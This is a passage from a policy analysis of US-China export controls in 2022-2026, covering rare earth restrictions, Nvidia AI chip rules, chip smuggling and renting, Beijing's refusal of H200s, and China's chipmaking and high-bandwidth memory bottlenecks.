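The other reason is price. Suppose a refinery outside China needs $80 a kilogram to cover its costs, and the Chinese price is $60 in normal years and $300 during a restriction. If the refinery takes five years to build and the restriction lasts two, it opens when the price is back at $60 and loses $20 on every kilogram. A redesigned motor keeps saving money after the price falls, but a refinery makes money only while the price stays above its costs. A short restriction can therefore lead to many patents without adding much refining capacity.

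Alfaro and colleagues attribute the fall in rare earth prices after 2011 mainly to China relaxing its export limits, and partly to the inventions that let buyers use less. China may not have set out to ruin its competitors, but the effect on Molycorp was the same as if it had, and an investor today has to assume that prices could fall that way again.

### China's own export controls

China adopted an Export Control Law in 2020, modelled heavily on the American system, with lists of controlled goods and of restricted foreign organisations. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export graphite and two metals used in electronics, gallium and germanium. Late in 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

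The largest escalation came in 2025. In April, China answered President Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. In mid-May, after a dispute over American rules on Huawei's chips, it stopped rare earth exports altogether, according to CSIS. Washington retaliated by restricting chip-design software and suspending licences for aviation equipment. In June, both governments backed down. China promised rare earth licences, and the United States lifted its new controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

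At the end of September, the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its lists. China replied in October by adding five more rare earths to its controls and claiming authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States does for foreign goods made with its technology. IFP (2025) reports that the new rules also covered refining equipment, technical information and help from Chinese nationals. Such rules slow the building of substitutes, as Britain tried to do by keeping its spinning machines at home. After talks in South Korea, both sides suspended their new measures for a year.

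| Chinese restriction | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | Late 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
| Five more rare earths, refining technology and goods made abroad | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China extended the truce on rare earths by only two months on 9 November 2026, the day before it would have lapsed (Global Rift, 2026, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*). Later that month, it also extended its suspension of the ban on the other metals until January 2027 (Open Magazine, 2026, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*).

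Most of these measures are on hold, but some buyers are still running short. Kwon (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper ETNews on 1 December that makers of laser equipment for chip factories couldn't get enough germanium parts. Japan has fared worse. China imposed controls aimed at Japan in January 2026, and Chinese rare earth shipments there fell by 78% in the first two months.

### What buyers are paying for

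Most of the alternative sources that buyers have financed since 2023 are still years from full production. Camba's *The Burn and the Choke* (2026) lists a mine with its own refinery at Nolans in Australia, a separation plant in Norway, a planned Canadian facility for samarium and gadolinium, and American projects in California, Texas and Utah. Camba expects these projects to weaken China's position significantly if they reach their planned capacity by the early 2030s. New supplies of light rare earths should come first, because the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium are harder to separate and have small markets.

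Lynas's heavy rare earth plant in Malaysia was quicker, and began producing dysprosium in May 2025, a month after China introduced its licences. Lynas must have planned this before April, so the licences can't have caused it, and any estimate of their effect should include that output in the baseline.

Governments have also started to deal with the price problem directly. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought shares in MP Materials and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, well above the Chinese price at the time. MP Materials agreed to build a second magnet factory, which is planned to start up in 2028 and raise the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. The guaranteed price lets the company survive if China sells freely again, though taxpayers then pay the difference.

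A truce that Beijing renews two months at a time worries buyers of rare earths, who might lose their supply, but it also gives private investors a reason to wait before building refineries, because prices could fall as soon as relations improve. In the game above, an unreliable seller makes the target more likely to build. When the seller can cut the material's price, that result applies to a government planning for a crisis, but much less to a company that has to make a profit.

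### Which restrictions will last longer

Camba argues that American chip controls will stay effective longer than China's rare earth restrictions. High prices and fear lead buyers to finance alternatives, so each Chinese restriction makes the next one weaker. The methods for refining rare earths are decades old, and Western companies invented many of them. A refinery built today will still make a product that buyers want in ten years. Chips keep improving, so by the time a country learns to copy this year's chip, better ones are available.

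The contrast between a fixed standard and a moving one is the best part of the argument, and the history of the centrifuge supports it.

The claim that China can use this weapon only once or twice is weaker. China used it in 2010, twice in 2025 and again in 2026, and it still worked. Camba cites Japan as a country that learned from 2010 and diversified, yet shipments to Japan fell by 78%. That figure doesn't show how much Japanese factories suffered, since they may have had stocks or other suppliers, but Japan was clearly still trading with China after fifteen years of effort. Buyers leave a supplier after a threat only if somebody keeps paying for the alternative when prices fall.

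Camba also argues that a ban hurts China's own magnet makers, because traders hoard and domestic prices rise, as they did by about 40% in August 2025. Hoarding may explain a brief rise, but over a longer period an export limit leaves more of the metal in China. In the model of Alfaro and colleagues, such a limit helps Chinese manufacturers until foreign firms learn to use less.

American controls also push China to develop substitutes. When Washington cut off chip-design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved money to Chinese software firms, and according to CSIS the effort remained urgent after the ban ended. Camba's case also assumes that few chips are smuggled into China, based on an estimate that smuggling in 2024 supplied 6 to 10% of the country's AI computing power. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is about a third.

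The American chip controls are mainly meant to delay China, so they have to last. China, however, has used rare earths mainly to bargain, which requires a threat only until the other side gives way. Washington gave way in June 2025, when it allowed H20 sales, and again that autumn, when it suspended its rule on subsidiaries. Camba accepts that the second concession was a real gain for Beijing.

If the new refineries open on schedule, China's leverage will start to shrink in the early 2030s, which gives Beijing a reason to use it before then. The current truce on rare earths expires years before most of those plants could replace Chinese supply.

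## AI chips sold to China, 2022 to 2026

China's hold over rare earths helped persuade Washington to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to Chinese companies in the summer of 2025. Beijing then discouraged those companies from buying them. In 2026 it did the same on a larger scale with the H200, a much stronger chip. Supporters of chip sales argue that a steady supply of American chips will keep China from making its own, and Beijing's refusal is the closest thing to a test of that claim.

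### One rule after another

The US Commerce Department ranks chips by "total processing performance", roughly the number of calculations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. Nobody publishes the share of China's demand that each rule blocked, so the closest measure of how much each rule restricted on paper is the score of the best chip Nvidia could still sell there.

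The US export rule of October 2022 restricted a chip only if its processing performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and the H800, which calculated as fast as its restricted chips but had slower links. The H800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, against 900 for the H100. Slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers found ways to work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

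In October 2023 Washington dropped the condition about links between chips, and the A800 and H800 became illegal to sell to China. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, scored about 2,400 for processing power, or 15% of an H100's score. But it had more and faster memory than the H100, which matters most for inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. China legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). A million H20s have the processing power of about 150,000 H100s, but they are more useful for inference than that many H100s.

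The H20 ban of April 2025 lasted only three months. Chinese firms had bought heavily beforehand, so it probably caused more alarm than shortage.

The H200, which Washington agreed to license in January 2026, scores as high as the H100 and has nearly twice the memory, so the United States was offering China a better chip than the one it had banned in 2022. Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell line, were more than twice as powerful and remained banned. American officials approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

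The rule of November 2026 extended the controls to renting. A data centre abroad now needs a licence if the American chips it provides to Chinese companies have a combined score above 12 million, as Morrison Foerster explains. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer chips than DeepSeek used for V3. The rule also combines the scores of sites that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a job between buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

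BIS presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether past rentals were legal can be disputed. Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, which leaves a large gap, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis.

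| Rule | Announced denial | Effective denial | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 threshold | The H100, but not the H800, which calculated as fast | Slight | 12 months |
| October 2023 tightening | 85% of an H100's processing power per chip | Partial, because firms bought about a million weaker chips in 2024 and smuggled or rented better ones | 18 months |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | All the AI chips Nvidia made for China | Slight, because firms had stocks | 3 months |
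| H20 sales resume, July 2025 | 85% per chip again | High for new legal supply, because Beijing discouraged purchases | 6 months |
| H200 licences, January 2026 | More than half per chip, compared with Blackwell | High for new legal supply, because Beijing held back imports | 10 months, until Nvidia stopped shipping |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Most of the 30% of their computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad | Not yet clear | In force |

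None of the first five arrangements lasted longer than 18 months, less time than it takes to build a chip factory. A Chinese planner deciding in 2023 whether to finance a factory could not have predicted which chips would be for sale when it opened.

### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

Nanos and his co-authors estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including the rest of the server and cooling. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the true figure in H100-equivalents would be higher. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 covers only the period to the end of 2025 and has an upper limit of 1.6 million, so the two estimates are compatible.

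SemiAnalysis bases part of its case on public trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Small mismatches are normal because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the server. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figure. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only servers full of AI chips cost that much. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

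Licensed servers would look the same in these figures, so some of the $11 billion could be lawful. The method also misses servers that smugglers declare as something else and chips re-exported from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes to be the largest source.

Chinese firms can also rent AI computing power from data centres abroad, which requires no smuggling. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that they get roughly 30% of their AI computing power this way (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Before the November rule, the think tank IFP projected that this rented capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

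If the 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent are 30% of their total, they have about 3.3 million, of which 2.3 million are inside China. That fits Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.9 million inside China a year earlier. If smuggled chips still make up about a third of the stock inside China, then about 30% of Chinese firms' computing power is rented, 23% is smuggled and 47% comes from legal imports or Chinese-made chips. Renting and smuggling, which Washington is now trying to stop, would then account for more than half of their supply.

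Stockpiles delay the effect of a ban, though they don't add to supply in the long run. In November 2023, a month after Washington banned sales of the H800 to China, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough Nvidia chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. Anyone who judged the ban by Tencent's progress over the following year would have concluded that it had no effect.

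Chip counts can also overstate how much computing gets done. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may sit unused, partly because state-owned telecoms companies bought them and ran their data centres badly. It suggests that the controls may have encouraged some of this waste by convincing officials that AI chips were a strategic good, though it calls the evidence weak. If so, this effect would have raised spending without raising capability.

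### What Chinese firms have lost

Prices are the clearest sign that the controls hurt. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan each. The controls don't explain the whole rise, since Lau says equipment prices have been high all year and will stay high in 2027. But buyers with an easy legal alternative would not have paid three times as much for a chip that Washington had agreed to license.

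Chinese companies aren't short of money. Tencent's capital spending rose 527% from a year earlier to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 alone, so all the chips that Chinese firms own or rent would amount to about a seventh of one year's production. In March 2025, Epoch AI's survey of large AI clusters found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey counted chips by location, so those that Chinese firms rented in Malaysia counted as Malaysian.

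Tencent and Alibaba both reported their results within days of the November rule. According to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026), Lau called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said Tencent's next model might take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he told analysts. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, cut the forecast for cloud growth in the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%, Wang (2026) reports on the Chinese news site iFeng. Wu also said Alibaba might lower its goal of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032.

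These statements are good evidence of what the companies expect, but a chief executive who has to lower a forecast has a reason to blame someone else's policy. A business that grows by 30% is also not in much trouble. The slowdown is relative to Alibaba's plans, which are the right comparison for judging a restriction.

Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax were the most vulnerable because they would have to rent computing power from their larger rivals. Ho expects Chinese companies to release new models much more slowly. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers like DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

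The supply of rented chips began to shrink before any licence deadline arrived. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to a South Korean report that SemiAnalysis cites. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Banks have paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance. A rule that frightens suppliers and lenders can cut supply by more than its text requires, as happened in 2007, when American exporters stopped selling to Chinese firms rather than risk a fine.

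The Chinese technology site TMTPost reports that, in the same results, Wu said total capital spending might fall somewhat but Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese computing power, with the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* quotes Wu as saying that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected". The Chinese magazine Caixin reports that Alibaba expects most of its additional AI computing power after 2027 to come from its own chip unit, T-Head.

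Alibaba is also training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. Chinese companies had usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference, so a domestic chip is now replacing foreign ones in the harder job. The earlier controls may have caused this, but the November rule can't have, because Alibaba announced the training on the day the rule took effect.

### Why the gap between models is a poor measure

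People often judge the chip controls by how far the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones. In July 2025, AI Frontiers found the two countries' models fairly evenly matched on benchmarks and called Chinese labs fast followers at worst. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used benchmark scores to put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available American models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI estimated in October that models anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is probably wider.

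Denying chips to China can limit how many people it can serve with AI, even if its models are nearly as good as American ones. A small gap between models therefore doesn't show that denying chips achieves little. Suppose an American company has 100 units of computing power and a Chinese one has 20, and each uses 10 to train an equally good model. The American company has 90 units left to run its model for customers and the Chinese company has 10, so the Chinese company can do only a ninth as much work. Something like this happened to DeepSeek in 2025, when it had to restrict access to its R1 model, presumably because it couldn't meet demand.

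The leaks make the gap even harder to interpret. Chinese labs have used smuggled and rented chips, so their models partly reflect chips the rules were meant to deny them. A small gap may therefore be evidence that the controls were badly enforced, not that well-enforced controls would fail.

Chinese labs also learn from American ones, whose published methods and products show them what works. Lau says that computing efficiency in training and inference doubles every year. By a rough calculation, if a model's quality depended only on chips and efficiency, a lab with a quarter of the leader's chips would be two years behind. A lab three months behind would need 84% of the leader's chips, and Chinese labs are very unlikely to have that many given the difference in scale. They probably make up for much of the shortfall by learning from the leader and concentrating chips on a few training runs.

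A gap can also stay the same while both sides speed up or slow down. The best evidence that chip denial slows Chinese AI is still the complaints of the affected companies and the prices they pay, though neither measures the delay in months.

### Six hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong

Washington's offer of the H200 had little effect at first. On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Nvidia had shipped "very few" of the chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, a quantity he called "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

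By then the main obstacle was Beijing. The Information reported that month that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. The first deliveries arrived in August under case-by-case Chinese licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington had approved up to about 100,000 chips for each buyer, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

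In early November, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the chips to China but did not explain why.

The figure of 600,000 stockpiled H200s may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October. At $25,000 a chip, that would buy about 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Kessler's testimony suggests that few had arrived before mid-July, so most of the sales should have appeared in that quarter. Perhaps buyers hadn't yet paid for all the chips, or some of the stockpile came by other routes. Even a stockpile of 100,000 would show that Beijing was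 holding back chips that Chinese companies wanted.

If the figure is right, Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power. The chips would increase the total inside China by about a quarter, and they have about two-thirds the processing power of all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

The argument for keeping restrictions below the level that provokes a response depends on China accepting the chips it is offered. If the Chinese government turns them away, Chinese-made chips remain as valuable as they would be under a ban, and renewed supply no longer holds back their development.

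Beijing has still let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while trying to keep inference for Chinese chipmakers. This makes sense for a government that wants computing power now and a chip industry later. But it is a bad outcome for a restricting state that sells chips to discourage its rival from developing substitutes, because the sales help the rival train models and take few customers from Chinese chipmakers.

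Chinese companies would buy more if they could. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weak enough to sell to China legally, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. That is about twice what China spent on H20s. If Beijing allows all the cards in, American chips will still compete with Chinese ones for a large part of the market, and the H200 refusal will look much less like a general policy.

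### Would Beijing have refused anyway?

China had reasons to protect its chipmakers long before the 2022 export controls. It was already planning for self-sufficiency, and it has protected other industries even when nobody was threatening to cut off foreign supplies. In the second half of the 2010s, for example, it subsidized electric cars only if their batteries came from approved makers, which in practice excluded the leading South Korean firms. Chinese battery makers came to dominate the world market.

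On this reading, Beijing refused the H200 because China's own chips had become good enough to be worth protecting. In 2020 it couldn't have kept out Nvidia's chips without crippling Chinese AI companies, because there was little to replace them with. By 2026 there were Chinese alternatives. Lau says that these chips can fully support inference, and Lau's colleague James Mitchell says that output on them is far higher than anyone expected a year ago.

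The timing also fits the opposite reading. Beijing left companies free to buy Nvidia's chips until Washington had restricted sales and then offered the chips again. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. That aim gave China a good reason not to buy, and according to the Financial Times, Chinese officials found the remarks insulting and responded by discouraging purchases of the H20.

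Both explanations predict that Beijing would start refusing chips in about 2025, so the refusal alone doesn't show which is right. Most plausibly, China would have built an AI chip industry anyway and the controls led it to protect its home market sooner, though nobody knows by how many years. In the game above, a restriction that brought the target's factories forward by three years backfired only if it cut the target's supply by less than 6.4%. Those numbers are invented, but Chinese companies seem to have lost a far larger share of their supply since the H800 ban.

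The refusal is stronger evidence about what to expect from now on. Whatever its original motive, Beijing has turned down American chips twice, even though doing so hurt its own companies considerably. Another offer is unlikely to persuade it to abandon factories it has already paid for.

### The argument over selling

Nvidia chief Jensen Huang has argued for years that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers. In May 2025, a month after the H20 ban, he called the controls a failure. He said they had given Chinese companies government support and a reason to hurry, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Programmers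 who learn Nvidia's software tend to keep using it, so on this view each chip sold in China also helps keep the rest of the world on American technology.

ITIF, a Washington think tank for technology policy, similarly argues that denying chips to China gives Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor. Huawei can spend the revenue on better chips and eventually sell them abroad, while American companies lose money they would have spent on research.

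Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the most powerful AI systems would need millions of chips and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he added that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the decisive years for AI will probably come before it catches up. He sees no reason to help China's AI industry in that period. FDD and others who oppose sales add that China will pursue self-sufficiency whether or not Americans sell to it, so a sale gives China computing power now without making it dependent on American chips in the long run.

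Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, disagree mainly about whether selling chips to China reduces its effort to make its own. Neither is neutral, since Nvidia earns money from chip sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies. China's behaviour since 2025 supports Amodei's view that sales do not reduce this effort. It bought some H200s for training, reserved other work for its own chips and kept investing in chipmaking.

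Huang could reasonably reply that the offer came too late. By January 2026, Chinese companies had seen Washington ban the H100, the H800 and the H20 in turn, and a steady supply since 2022 might have left Beijing less worried about depending on American chips. A refusal in 2026 can't show what would have happened without the controls. But this argument is a better criticism of the 2022 controls than a reason to sell H200s today, because a new licence doesn't restore the trust that would have made sales effective.

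The argument about foreign markets has little support so far. AI Frontiers found that, by mid-2025, data centres outside China used Western chips almost exclusively. The only exception it cited was a plan for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the government there retracted. Huawei couldn't make enough chips for China, let alone for export. That could change once Chinese factories meet demand at home. The November rule may speed up that change, because buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil now need licences for American chips even if they have no Chinese customers.

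## Chipmaking tools, memory and China's own AI chips

Huawei's shortage of AI chips begins with its suppliers. Huawei designs its Ascend chips itself with specialised software, and a factory, usually one run by SMIC, prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The chip then goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. Each stage needs products that only a few foreign firms make well, and the United States and its allies restrict many of them.

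Printing takes lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and its government has never let it ship one to China. ASML also makes most of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these, known as immersion machines, can still produce chips of the 7-nanometre class if the factory exposes each wafer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. (Smaller nanometre figures mean denser circuits.)

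| What the factory needs | Main foreign suppliers | Restriction | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Complete | None known |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Licences for newer models and some factories | Large stock bought early |
| Machines for etching, coating and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Depends on the machine and the factory | Unrestricted factories next door |
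| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Advanced types since December 2024 | Stockpiles and smuggling |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Software for the newest type of transistor | SMIC uses an older type |

### Machines that got in anyway

China has stockpiled 343 immersion DUV machines, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometre chips, according to a Centre for Technology & Statecraft report described in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). The centre thinks up to 90 DUV machines a year may have reached the country. China provided 41% of ASML's revenue in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu (2026).

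Many such sales were legal because, for most machines, American rules depend on which factory is buying. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One made advanced chips and was restricted. The other declared that it made only older chips, so it could import machines that the first couldn't. Lam Research couldn't ship one kind of etching chamber from its American factories to an advanced Chinese plant, but it could sell the same chamber from Malaysia if no Americans took part. The memory maker CXMT escaped some restrictions when Washington changed how it measured memory circuits, though CXMT's process hadn't changed.

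*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories used the delay to order years' worth of machines. Huawei bought almost no foreign chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent an estimated $7.3 billion on it through a network of related companies and became the world's fourth-largest buyer.

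The machines still need spare parts and repairs. Americans are barred from servicing them at restricted factories, but Dutch and Japanese engineers have continued to do so. In The Wire China, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that the Dutch and Japanese governments want their engineers to stay partly because Chinese firms could otherwise take the machines apart and copy them. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that an American ban on selling or servicing any machine with American content would cripple or stop existing Chinese factories within six months. If that is right, the allies have a great deal of unused leverage.

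The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would cover immersion machines and support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash* (2026). The 150-day wait would also give Chinese factories time to stock up on parts.

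### Wafers and memory bought in time

Huawei lost access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2020 but later got about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Patel, Kourabi and their co-authors estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the Ascend 910B has one while the 910C has two. Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, so in principle the TSMC dies were enough for all of them.

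Memory followed the same pattern. Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until 31 December to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. Including earlier purchases and those from other sellers, Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips. Some more HBM arrived later, attached to non-working chips that buyers wanted only for the memory.

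Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 therefore shows little about what China can make without foreign help. The stocks were due to run out in 2026, which makes that year a better test.

### Where the 2026 chips come from

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It bases this estimate on the total memory Huawei could get.

| Memory | Ascend model | Chips in 2026 |
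|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM left over from earlier years | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips still depend on foreign HBM. Chinese HBM supports only 16% of them, and that figure may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November and that Huawei doesn't name the source of the HBM it ships.

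In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, because there would be enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. They were about right on Chinese HBM but wrong on the total. Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM, though it has half the 910C's memory speed. The 950PR suits the stage in which a model processes a user's request, which needs a lot of calculation but less memory traffic. Huawei can then save its HBM for the 950DT, which suits the stage in which the model generates its answer.

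The workaround increases the number of chips more than their performance. Nvidia's B300, a current chip, does about seven times as many low-precision calculations a second as an Ascend 950. If a 950DT costs around $20,000 and a B300 around $40,000, the B300 does only 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and the two chips move data to and from memory at about the same speed per dollar. Epoch AI expects the gap in calculations per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia's next designs arrive.

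Software widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from engineers Huawei sent, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for memory. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, notes that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as supply tightened, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese firms raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that some analysts expect domestic chips to reach that share. Chinese firms can do so without making many chips because Nvidia's new sales in China are close to zero.

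### Memory is the limit now

Fortune (2024) reported in November 2024 that SMIC was struggling to make 7-nanometre chips at steady volumes. Patel, Kourabi and their co-authors found that SMIC's production was no longer the main obstacle by autumn 2025. They put its capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies.

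SMIC reports a much larger total of 1.12 million wafers a month, counted as if each were eight inches across, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Advanced wafers are twelve inches across, so 60,000 of them equal about 135,000 eight-inch wafers, or 12% of the total, and the rest are for older chips.

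The scarcest part is HBM. CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, which SK Hynix and Samsung were already producing in 2024. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Jang (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business on 7 December that Morgan Stanley believes production began in November with 40% of the chips working, while the Japanese bank Nomura estimates 25%. The higher figure would mean 60% more usable memory from the same wafers. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

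Those yields may improve quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix also reportedly started at 10% to 20%, and people in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. But CXMT also has to convert ordinary memory lines, and its new packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, as CXMT raises the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month to 100,000. Nvidia's advantage in calculations per gigabyte of memory would grow from about three times to nine. The main limit would then move from memory to the chip itself, and so back to lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as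 many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips.

Chinese lithography is unlikely to remove that limit soon. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) describes a report that China has built its own DUV machines, but the Centre for Technology & Statecraft puts the gap between Chinese prototypes and series production at 14 years. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be ready before 2030. Huawei has therefore turned to stacking circuits, partly because the machines that bond the layers are mostly free of export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. A partial restriction can thus steer the target's effort toward technology the rules don't cover.

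### The programme China already had

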